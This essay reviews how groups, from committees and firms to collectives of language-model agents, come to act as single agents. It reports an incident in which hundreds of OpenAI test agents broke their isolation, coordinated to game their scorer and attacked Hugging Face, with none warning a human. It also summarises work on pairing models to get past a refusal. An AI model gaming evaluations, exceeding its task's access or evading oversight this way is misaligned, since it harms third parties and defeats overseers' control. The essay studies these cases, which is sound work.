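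This is a version of Dennett's intentional stance that can clearly fail. Unlike Bratman's conditions, it doesn't require the members to know about one another or intend anything together. "Rational" here usually means that the decision-maker chooses the best response, the policy with the highest expected utility given how everything else behaves.

The main example is a common design for a learning machine with two parts, the actor and the critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. Neither part tries to maximise the reward itself, because the actor's utility is the critic's prediction and the critic's utility depends only on how accurate that prediction is.

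Suppose a delivery robot works this way, and its reward is a tip. The main road gets it to the customer early 70 per cent of the time, and the back road 20 per cent of the time. Customers tip with a probability of 0.9 if the robot is early and 0.1 if it is late. An accurate critic predicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for the main road and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the back road, so the actor takes the main road. Now suppose customers start coming home later, and the two tipping probabilities swap. The critic's predictions become 0.34 for the main road and 0.74 for the back road, and the actor switches to the back road.

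A single agent that wanted tips would have made the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for any such probabilities when there are two actions and two possible results. This explains how the robot as a whole can have an incentive to influence its arrival time, even though a standard analysis of either part alone finds none. Other researchers had suggested treating such a system as one agent, but they hadn't shown why this was legitimate.

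The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly, and it covers changes to the roads and the customers but not to the critic. If someone altered the critic to predict large tips for the back road, the actor would take the back road, but the simple model can't represent that alteration. To predict the robot's behaviour afterwards, an observer would have to go back to treating it as two parts.

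### Shared goals and fixed rules

Members who want exactly the same thing can still fail the test. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with the same payoffs as the Hi-Lo game, where two players who each respond best to the other can settle on either High or Low. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick High for both. The detailed model therefore has two possible results where the simple model has one, so the pair isn't one agent.

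The same pair passes the test if each player instead assumes that the other will respond to their choice in the best way. Each then expects 2 from choosing High and 1 from choosing Low, so both choose High. Whether two people form one agent therefore depends on how they reason as well as what they want, which is similar to Bacharach's view of teams.

Another theorem shows that if each part of a group follows a rule that stays the same whatever the rest of the world is like, the parts can't together form an agent that adapts its policy to circumstances. For example, if the lamps on a street were together an agent that wanted to keep people safe, they would stay off in wartime, when lit streets attract bombers. But if each lamp simply switches on at dusk, they will come on as usual. Each lamp's rule responds to dusk, but the rule doesn't change when the consequences of following it change.

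The theorem also requires the observer's description to distinguish conditions that the parts treat differently. Suppose the lamps come on in the dark but not in fog, and the observer records both as "poor visibility". In a foggy month the lamps will be off more often when visibility is poor, and the observer may wrongly conclude that the lamps' policy has changed.

Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help when developers have AI systems debate each other to expose each other's errors. Debate fails if the systems secretly pursue a common goal. But the theorem may be less reassuring than it seems. Once developers stop training a language model, it also follows a fixed rule in the theorem's sense, because the same text always produces the same probabilities. Yet the text may indicate that the consequences of its actions have changed, and the model may act accordingly.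 Two such debaters could adapt in every way that matters to the people relying on them and still not count as an adaptive agent under the theorem.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Few real groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country decides how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

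*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the world total. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point, and lose from everybody's. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from one citizen to the next.

The researchers then reduce citizens' taste for pollution, *a*, as a tax or a campaign might, and compute what the countries will do. The simpler model has no citizens. Each country is one agent whose utility, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², has the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learns from 1,000 of these changes how the citizens' new tastes affect the country's, and the researchers test the model on 500 changes left out of training. They compare it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the change. The errors below are averages, summed over the five countries.

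| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves procedure, citizens report their tastes, and payments make honesty the best choice for each of them. The country then picks the level of pollution with the highest total utility. The sum of utilities of this form has the same form. For example, three citizens whose values of *a* are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give their country an *A* of 1.5, and a tax that lowers each *a* by 0.1 reduces *A* to 1.2. The country is therefore exactly one utility maximiser, as Harsanyi's weighted sum would suggest. The remaining 5 per cent of error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

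In a median vote, the country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels, so for that vote it does what its median citizen wants, and her utility has the right form. The fit is slightly worse, probably because a tax that burdens some citizens more than others can change which citizen is the median.

A random dictatorship draws one citizen by lot and does what that citizen wants. The pollution level a citizen wants depends mainly on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which in the simulation can be more than three times as high for one citizen as for a neighbour. The tax lowers *a* by at most 0.1, from a starting value between 0.35 and 0.65. The result therefore depends more on who is drawn than on the tax, and a model can't predict the result without predicting the draw. The network does even worse than the baseline, perhaps because it fitted some of the chance variation in its training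 data.

The test measures how well one set of goals predicts what a group does. A country under a random dictator has consistent goals on any one day, namely the dictator's, but it fails the test because nobody can say beforehand whose goals those will be. A country with the same dictator for life would pass with no error. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the members had any part in choosing the goals.

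The simulation is only a proof of concept, as its designers say, and its conditions favour the idea. The citizens are perfect utility maximisers, and the countries' utilities have the same form as the citizens'. The researchers also assume that a tax changes a country's taste for its own pollution but not its relative dislike of world pollution. This is true under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves procedure but only a guess for the other two procedures.

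### Information that no member has alone

Another kind of test looks for synergistic information, which the members carry only jointly. Suppose a corridor has a light switch at each end, and flicking either one turns the light on or off. If you know the position of only one switch, you know nothing about whether the light is on, but if you know both, you know for certain. Two thermometers on the same wall carry redundant information about the temperature, because you can read it from either one. Information that only one source has is unique to it.

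Together, two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ reduce our uncertainty about a target *Y* by an amount *I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*), which we can divide into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic.

We can calculate how much information each source gives alone and how much they give together. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers need an extra rule to set one of the unknowns. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains that researchers have proposed many rules and that some of the aims behind them conflict. Suppose a safe opens only if two people both turn their keys, and each independently does so half the time. A common rule sets the redundancy equal to the information the less informative source gives alone, which yields 0.50 bits of synergy. Another method, which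 Riedl and Rosas work through in detail, yields 0.31 bits.

### Ten language models and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In every round, each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the group's size. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

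If all ten agents reason in the same way, they will usually fail. Suppose their guesses must add up to 137. When everyone guesses 13 the total is 130, and when everyone guesses 14 it is 140, so the group keeps alternating between too low and too high. To reach the target, some agents have to guess higher than others and keep doing so. Earlier research found that groups of people solve the game by settling into different roles.

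Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The plain version explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told the agents to consider what the others might guess and to adjust their own guess to complement the group's.

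He measured synergy in two ways. For each pair of agents, he measured how much their current guesses together reveal about their next guesses that neither guess reveals alone. For the whole group, he measured how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracted what each agent's guess predicts by itself. He also measured how much any three agents' guesses together reveal about the group's next error, as a sign that the agents had become aligned with the task.

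Short records can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each group's record with scrambled versions of it. In one version, he swapped the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but destroys individual roles. In the other, he shifted the agents' records in time, which keeps each agent's pattern but breaks the link between one agent's guesses and another's. These are some of his main results. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, so small values are evidence of an effect.

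| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| *p*-value for synergy in the whole group | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| *p*-value for three agents predicting the group's error | 0.976 | 0.858 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The groups showed some synergy under all three sets of instructions, but only the agents who thought about one another became aligned with the group's task. Even in those groups, three agents predicted the group's error no better than the best two of them. Riedl concludes that each agent had aligned itself with the total, because it got feedback only about the total. The agents with personas also differed from one another more consistently than the plain ones, and those who thought about others differed most consistently.

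The evidence for synergy is weaker than the tiny *p*-values make it seem. When Riedl tested the groups one at a time with the whole-group measure, only about 3.5 per cent were significant at the 5 per cent level, which is fewer than we would expect by chance. The evidence therefore depends on combining many weak results. It also depends on the choice of control. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed steady trends over time, pairs showed synergy under the first two sets of instructions but not the third (*p* = 0.991). When he removed the behaviour that simple agents would produce by following the feedback alone, synergy was significant only under the third set (*p* = 0.025). He considers the second control stricter, which is reasonable, but a robust effect would have appeared under both.

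The instructions did not significantly change how often the GPT-4.1 groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success on its own, but the combination of the two did (*p* = 0.014). This fits the idea that a team needs members who do different things towards the same goal. With other models, telling agents to think about others did not reliably improve success. Groups of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 60 per cent of the time with plain instructions, 75 per cent with personas, and 71 per cent with personas and the instruction to think about others. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded 11, 14 and 5.5 per cent of the time in the same three conditions.

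Agents based on Qwen3, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often got stuck in a way that shows how hard it is to act as part of a group. An agent would note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, recall that guesses have to be whole numbers, and reread the instructions. It had not accounted for the other agents changing their guesses in the meantime.

Researchers can also look for synergy inside a single system. Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on attention heads, the units in a language model that carry information from one word to another. Pairs of heads in the middle layers had the most synergy, while redundancy was greatest in the early and late layers. Switching off the synergistic heads hurt performance on complex tasks more than switching off the redundant ones. These findings come from trained networks, unlike Lee, Kondor and Ngo's theorems about pooled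 subagents. They show that some parts of a model depend heavily on one another, but those parts need not have goals.

### Integration without a goal

Synergy shows that the parts of a system are integrated, meaning that you have to consider them together to predict what will happen. A system can be integrated in this way without having a goal, as the two switches in the corridor are, even though they have as much synergy as two switches can have. Riedl similarly calls synergy a structural property and notes that very simple processes, such as contagion, can produce it.

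In his experiment, the goal came from the instructions, and he chose the group's error as the variable to predict. Riedl and Rosas would call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. Someone has to specify the task before applying this criterion, so it can't show that a group has adopted a goal nobody gave it.

A group can also act as one agent without any synergy. If ten soldiers have learned the same drill and carry it out in step, an observer can easily predict the squad by treating it as a single agent. But each soldier's movements give the same information as the others'. If the squad's current position gives one bit of information about its next position, so does each soldier's, and the whole-group score is 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl and Rosas warn that a negative score is inconclusive because it counts redundant information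 once for every member.

Whether a group is an agent is a different question from whether it is intelligent, though people sometimes confuse the two. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group's doing better than its best member could do alone. A pub quiz team can meet this standard because one member knows football and another knows opera, yet have no plans in common the next day. A government that pursues the same foolish policy for ten years fails the standard if its ablest minister would have done better alone, but it is much easier to predict as an agent than the quiz team is.

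### What a pair can do and what it can intend

We might ask what a group can do before we ask what it wants. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes an agent's situation as a table. Each row is something the agent can do, each column is a possible state of its environment, and each cell is the resulting outcome.

Suppose Petra and Sam share a market stall. Each can bring fruit or flowers, and the day may be wet or dry. The team's table of outcomes has four rows, one for each combination of their choices, and two columns, one for each kind of weather. Petra's own table has two rows and four columns, because Sam's choice is part of her environment. Both tables contain the same eight outcomes, and Petra is a subagent of the team. A team that has promised never to bring only flowers has three rows left and is also a subagent of the original team. Garrabrant and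 colleagues prove that these two moves, giving up options and handing choices over to the environment, are enough to produce every subagent.

Teams and members are the same type of object here, which meets Kulveit's first requirement for a scale-free theory. But the tables don't show whether Petra and Sam are one agent, since we can also draw a four-row table for Petra and a stranger in Lima. The framework assumes that an agent can freely choose any of its rows, but whether a group can do so is what we need to find out. In Hi-Lo, for example, the pair has a row for High and High, but two players who only respond to each other may never reach it. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that they haven't yet added probabilities, which the framework needs to express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

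A reader of Kulveit's conversation with Claude proposed a simple criterion that includes goals. We can ascribe intent to a decision if some beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice. The reader applied this to matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose to show heads, show tails or toss their coin. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ.

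Suppose both players toss their coins. Each may have had a good reason, because a player who thinks the other can foresee a deliberate choice does best by tossing. If we treat the pair as one agent that controls both coins, nothing outside it is left to be uncertain about. An expected utility maximiser can't prefer a toss to all of its possible results, so at least one deliberate choice would have been just as good, and the pair has no intention in tossing even though each player does.

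If one player had deliberately shown heads and the other tails, the pair would have met the criterion, because we can imagine an agent that wants exactly that result. This makes the criterion too loose, since even two strangers in different cities would have a joint intention whenever each makes a deliberate choice. It is also too strict about groups that care about fairness. The family that tosses a coin for the violin has chosen the toss on purpose, but under the criterion it can't have intended to.

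### Goals that fit anything

Dennett's problem with the lectern also arises for the causal test. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything is a perfectly rational agent if its utility is constant. For example, a firm that values every outcome equally can't make a mistake. To exclude such cases, they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

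This excludes the street lamps but not every case of an empty goal. A firm whose prices change for no reason whenever the market changes would still meet both parts of the definition, because its policy varies and any policy is a best response for a firm that doesn't care about the outcome. An observer can exclude this firm only by saying in advance what it wants and checking whether its prices fit that goal. The voting simulation did this by fixing the form of each country's utility and testing it on new taxes, and the random dictatorships failed the test.

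Fixing the form of the goal is also risky, because a group may want something that the form leaves out. A country that polluted to spite its neighbour would look irrational in a model where countries care only about their own output and the world total. A group may also behave as one agent only in conditions that nobody has tested. Firms in a cartel might compete hard over small contracts and fix the price of large ones, and a researcher who varied only the small contracts would conclude that the firms were separate agents. Groups that are still learning are also difficult to assess, because the models that Jørgensen and colleagues use describe behaviour after everyone has settled down, and some learning systems cycle without settling.

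Tests of synergy can also miss it. If a third switch on the landing also controls the corridor light, the positions of any two switches reveal nothing about whether the light is on, so a test of pairs alone will find no synergy. Riedl acknowledges that his pairwise measure misses such cases. Researchers could test larger sets, but Riedl and Rosas report that a full analysis becomes intractable with six or more sources.

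The tests also need different kinds of evidence. Someone with only the logs of what a group of AI agents did can look for synergy, though Riedl and Rosas caution that patterns in observed behaviour don't establish causes. To find out whether the agents were pursuing a common goal, that person would have to predict what a single agent with that goal would do if something changed, such as the reward for success, and then run the agents again with that change.

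## How a group's goals come to differ from its members' goals

A committee can choose something that every member thinks is worse than another available option, even if nobody lies or miscounts. As in the discursive dilemma, this can happen when a majority vote combines opinions that are each sensible. Whoever decides the order of the votes also gains power over the result.

### Whoever orders the votes

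Suppose a village hall committee has inherited some money and can spend it on a new roof, a stage or a kitchen. Its three members rank these options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | roof | stage | kitchen |
| Amir | stage | kitchen | roof |
| Joan | kitchen | roof | stage |

Ruth and Joan prefer the roof to the stage, Ruth and Amir prefer the stage to the kitchen, and Amir and Joan prefer the kitchen to the roof. Each member has a clear favourite, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

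Committees often vote on two options and then put the winner against the next one. This committee picks the roof over the stage, the stage over the kitchen, and the kitchen over the roof, so the last option always wins. For example, if it starts with the roof and the stage, the roof wins and then loses to the kitchen. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides how the committee spends the money.

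Members who see this coming may vote differently. Suppose Joan is in the chair and puts the kitchen last in the voting order. Ruth realises that if the roof wins the first vote, it will lose to the kitchen, which she likes least. So she votes for the stage, which wins with Amir's support and then beats the kitchen, leaving Joan with the option she likes least. Joan could still have got the kitchen by putting the roof last, because Amir would then have voted for the kitchen to stop the roof. The chair can therefore keep her power when everyone looks ahead, provided she knows that they will.

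Suppose a supplier offers the same kitchen at a higher price, and all three members rank it just below the cheaper one. If they vote for what they prefer at each step, the stage beats the cheaper kitchen, the roof beats the stage, and the expensive kitchen beats the roof. The committee ends up buying the expensive kitchen. An observer who treated the committee as a single agent might conclude that it prefers to pay more, although all three members would rather have saved the money.

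Cycles occur only when members disagree in a particular way. If three members rank three options, and each member is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or one in 18. No cycle can occur if the number of members is odd, the options lie on a single scale, such as price, and each member prefers options closer to his or her favourite. The order of votes therefore matters most in groups whose members care about several unrelated things.

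### Targets that replace purposes

Most organisations vote on few decisions and leave the rest to officers, whom they judge by measurable results. Suppose an insurer pays the manager of its helpline a bonus for keeping calls short. Solving a caller's problem takes twelve minutes. The staff can instead read out a standard answer in four minutes, but this helps only one caller in five, and the others ring back. On average, each caller rings five times, so the insurer spends 20 minutes on each problem instead of 12.

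The average call has become much shorter, and the manager gets her bonus. The shareholders pay for more staff time, the callers are angry, and the staff dislike reading out useless answers. Even the manager doesn't care about short calls for their own sake. But someone who assumes the helpline's goal is to keep calls short will predict its behaviour well, including, for example, which new software it will choose.

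The American bank Wells Fargo set its sales staff targets for new accounts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank in 2016 because staff had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. By the bank's own analysis, customers may not have authorised about 1.5 million deposit accounts. Neither the customers nor the shareholders wanted such accounts, and the staff wanted to keep their jobs.

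The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if a job has several parts and only one is easy to measure, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest, so an employer may do better to weaken the reward. The insurer could also count solved problems instead of minutes. But its directors would first have to notice that something is wrong, which is hard when the figures they see have improved.

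Delegation shows that a firm can reliably pursue an aim that nobody in it values, and that asking people what they value is a poor way to discover that aim. It doesn't show that a firm has a mind of its own, since an individualist can explain the helpline with just the manager's wish for a bonus and the rule for awarding it.

### Rules that outlast their alternatives

A group's agenda can also come from competition between groups. Suppose fifty charities spend everything they raise on their cause, while fifty others put part of it into reserves and fundraising. Each year, 10 per cent of the spenders close, but only 2 per cent of the savers do. After twenty years, about 6 spenders (50 × 0.9²⁰) and 33 savers (50 × 0.98²⁰) remain. The savers' share has risen from half to about 85 per cent, although no charity has changed its policy and every donor might prefer the money to go to the cause.

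This process is hard to separate from deliberate choice in real organisations. Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. Soon after an effective vaccine appeared in 1955, the charity took up birth defects instead of closing. This looks like an organisation putting its own survival first, but its staff and volunteers may simply have wanted to keep doing good together. We also hear more about charities that found a new cause than about those that closed when their work was done.

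Selection alone doesn't give a group the goal of surviving. A charity with large reserves may have them because its founder was cautious. To show that the charity aims to survive, an observer would have to find that it changes its habits when they endanger it, for instance by spending its reserves when a new law puts them at risk of confiscation.

Selection between groups can also change their members. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth et al., 2026) describes experiments with Avida, a system in which computer programs copy themselves and compete. Once selection acted on groups, programs that had been independent became specialised components of a larger unit. The comparison with a charity is limited, because its staff, unlike the programs, can leave and work elsewhere.

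### How a group changes its members

A group can reduce the gap between its goals and its members' goals by changing who belongs. Suppose half of a firm's employees believe in its mission. Each year, 20 per cent of the sceptics leave but only 5 per cent of the believers do, and the firm fills 80 per cent of the vacancies with believers. The share of believers will rise and settle at about 94 per cent, even if nobody changes their mind. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations come to have a character of their own largely through who joins and who leaves.

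Training can bring the goals of people who stay in a group closer to the group's own. A new employee on the insurer's helpline learns that good calls are short. At first she thinks this is foolish, but after ten years she may be proud of her four-minute average and teach others to keep their calls short. At least one member then shares the helpline's goal, but she acquired it by working there.

The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton have modelled how identity adds to this effect. In a simple version, suppose the firm has to pay an employee a bonus of 6 to make up for the extra effort of working carefully. If she comes to think of herself as part of the firm, careless work lowers her self-respect by the equivalent of 4, and a bonus of 2 is enough. An employer therefore has a reason to spend money on uniforms and ceremonies as well as on wages.

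Agreement between a group and its members is hard to interpret. If all the members endorse the group's agenda, they may have chosen it, or the group may have chosen or trained them. Kulveit's example of a cult whose members approve of what it does is an extreme case. To tell which happened, an observer would need to know what the members wanted before they joined and what happened to those who objected.

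### Capabilities and goals that emerge

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the capabilities and the goals that can emerge when AI systems interact. An emergent capability is something the group can do but no member can do alone. An emergent goal helps predict the group's behaviour but not any member's. A termite colony has both. One termite can't build a mound, and it would be odd to say that it was trying to, but ascribing that goal to the colony lets us predict a great deal about its behaviour.

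A group can gain a capability without gaining a goal. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others that combined a capable model, which refused harmful requests, with a weaker model that didn't. Each model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3 per cent of the time. When the researchers divided the work between the models, the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time, though the goal came entirely from the researchers.

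As an example of emergent goals, Hammond and colleagues imagine a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together they systematically shift users' political opinions. As with the insurer's helpline, each part meets its own target, and nobody asked for the overall result. But the bots would have a common goal only if they adjusted to keep opinion moving in the same direction, for example after the network changed its layout.

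Hammond and colleagues admitted that the subject was speculative. They knew of simple robots that build structures together without central control, but they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents such as those based on language models.

### Language models that follow the group

Experiments since then have shown that groups of language models can settle on choices that their members would not make alone. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In a typical run, fifty copies of one model each start with one of two opinions. At each step, the program picks a copy at random, shows it the others' current opinions, and prompts it to say which opinion it supports. The copies don't remember earlier steps.

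Groups of 50 copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards self-identification. But when 45 of the 50 copies started with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with it. The starting split didn't always matter. Gemma groups always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, wherever they started, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B always came to favour gender self-identification.

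Let *m* be the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for almost all models and topics, the probability that a copy picks the first opinion is close to

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Here *β* measures how strongly the copies follow the majority, *h* measures their own bias towards the first opinion, and tanh is a curve that rises from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

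Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, a copy picks the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. If 45 of the 50 members hold the second opinion, *m* is −0.8 and a copy picks the first only 8 per cent of the time. The group can then stay for a long time with about 47 members holding the opinion they are biased against. If the bias made copies in an evenly divided group pick the first opinion more than about 74 per cent of the time, the group would not get stuck this way, whatever opinions its members started with.

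More than 60 per cent of the topics fell within the range where Gemma groups can become trapped, compared with 60 per cent for Google's Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT. The researchers tested this prediction with new runs on 20 topics for each model, and it correctly separated the groups that stayed trapped from those that recovered. When they added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, the group kept the stubborn agents' opinion on the gender question, but on energy even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

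De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" to mean only that a group holds an opinion opposed to its members' bias. The copies did nothing harmful and could not argue with one another. The experimenters also supplied the opening majority, so the groups preserved an opinion they had been given rather than forming a new one.

Groups that agree on names come closer to forming a preference of their own. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) looks at groups of 24 copies of a model that have to agree on one of two words, and compares four models' initial preferences with the words their groups adopt. Some groups favoured one word although their members had started out neutral, and others agreed on the word their members had disfavoured. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes similar results by Ashery and colleagues in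 groups of up to 200 agents, which met in pairs with nobody in charge. A committed minority could also overturn an established name, and for some models about 2 per cent of the group was enough.

One possible explanation is that the agents drop one word more readily than the other after a failed match. A test of a single agent with no history wouldn't detect this tendency, but over many meetings the tendency would move the group toward the other word. These experiments give good evidence that you can't tell what a group of models will choose by testing them one at a time. They give much weaker evidence of emergent goals, because a group that has agreed on a name doesn't have to do anything to keep it.

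### Firms without people

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI agents with human-level general intelligence could form fully automated corporations. Such a corporation might have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members, an idea the paper takes from List and Pettit. These group agents might emerge as AI services trade with one another, or people might design them deliberately.

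Genewein and colleagues expect firms made up of AI agents to coordinate better than human ones. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, so the firm would need fewer layers of management. In the extreme case, all the employees would be copies of one agent. But human organisations benefit from specialised members, so Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of near-identical models can achieve more together than the same models working separately.

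Staffing a firm with copies of one AI would remove some causes of divergence. If every member ranks the options the same way, there are no voting cycles, and the firm has no sceptics to drive out. But the copy that runs the helpline could still have a target for short calls, and the copy in the sales department a target for new accounts. Competition would still remove automated firms whose rules didn't help them survive. Genewein and colleagues present all this as a plausible path rather than a forecast, and no company yet provides a test of it.

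### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in the largest known case of unplanned cooperation among advanced AI agents. Two METR staff members, whose organisation evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

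OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw, but an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs were impossible to break into that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered they could leave messages in a shared system, and asked for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

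These agents shared the aim of finding a general way to fool the program that would score them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would examine their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, so the agents could have passed by just submitting their answers.

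The agents soon divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for holding, vetoing and owning work. These rules sometimes failed, as when an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead because nobody had replied.

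Many agents put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that were running out of time and persuade them to try experiments that might end their runs. One reluctant volunteer was told that it had nothing left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. It appears to have gone ahead. But another agent, which had invented one of the experiments, cancelled its own attempt because the risk to its task was too great.

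Dissent was rare. During the main period of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another avoided damaging Hugging Face's systems but went on exploring them. An agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and gave up the idea when one of them vetoed it as manipulative. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, and none did.

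Najarro and colleagues ask whether norms that arise among agents in an AI collective then constrain those agents. That veto is a small piece of evidence that they can, since a norm stopped one agent. Much more often, the example of peers encouraged agents to continue, and one agent justified continuing partly by saying that its peers were doing the same.

The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records. These assistants were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The investigators warn that the assistants made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they have noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

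### One agent or many copies

About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, so it isn't surprising that they reasoned alike. But they didn't all have the same goal, because each had its own task and would get its own score. They also interfered with one another by overwriting shared work, ignoring requests to wait and, in one case, accidentally impersonating another agent.

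The agents also influenced one another's behaviour. Only about a fifth of those on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way in, and participation then rose rapidly to over 90 per cent. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is good evidence of what Hammond and colleagues call an emergent capability.

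The case for an emergent goal is weaker, because most members already wanted what the group was pursuing. The investigators had an AI classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An individualist could explain most of the attack by these motives and the message board.

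The agents that sacrificed their own tasks are harder to explain in this way. We would expect an agent to end its run early if its goal was "find a method that works for everyone", but not if its goal was "pass my own test". One volunteer weighed the total benefit to the group, much as a player does in Bacharach's team reasoning. However, many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they were giving up little. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions. The investigators did not examine that possibility.

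The group could survive the loss of some members. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time, and that newcomer became the main coordinator of the work on the scorer. But early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. They included the most important coordinators of the attack, which had largely died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. A firm that lost its managers would try to appoint new ones, so the agents behaved more like a coalition with a shared project than like a firm. However, those that remained may have had no reason to continue, since so many had gone at once and the group had learned so little about the scorer.

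## Whether parts cooperate more reliably at lower levels of life

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated for about five days, while the 30 trillion or so cells in a human body cooperate for decades. Comparisons like this suggest that cooperation is more reliable at lower levels, so that cells in a body cooperate more reliably than animals in a group, and animals in a group more reliably than groups in an alliance. If so, an observer can be more confident in treating a monkey as one agent than in treating a troop as one, and more confident about a troop than about two troops that share a waterhole.

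Biologists define "cooperation" more broadly than philosophers do. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) call a trait cooperative if it benefits another individual and evolved at least partly because of that benefit, so a cell can cooperate without intending anything. Likewise, something is in a cell's interest if it tends to leave more copies of the cell's genes in later generations. A cheat is a cell or animal that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing its share.

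### Why relatives help each other

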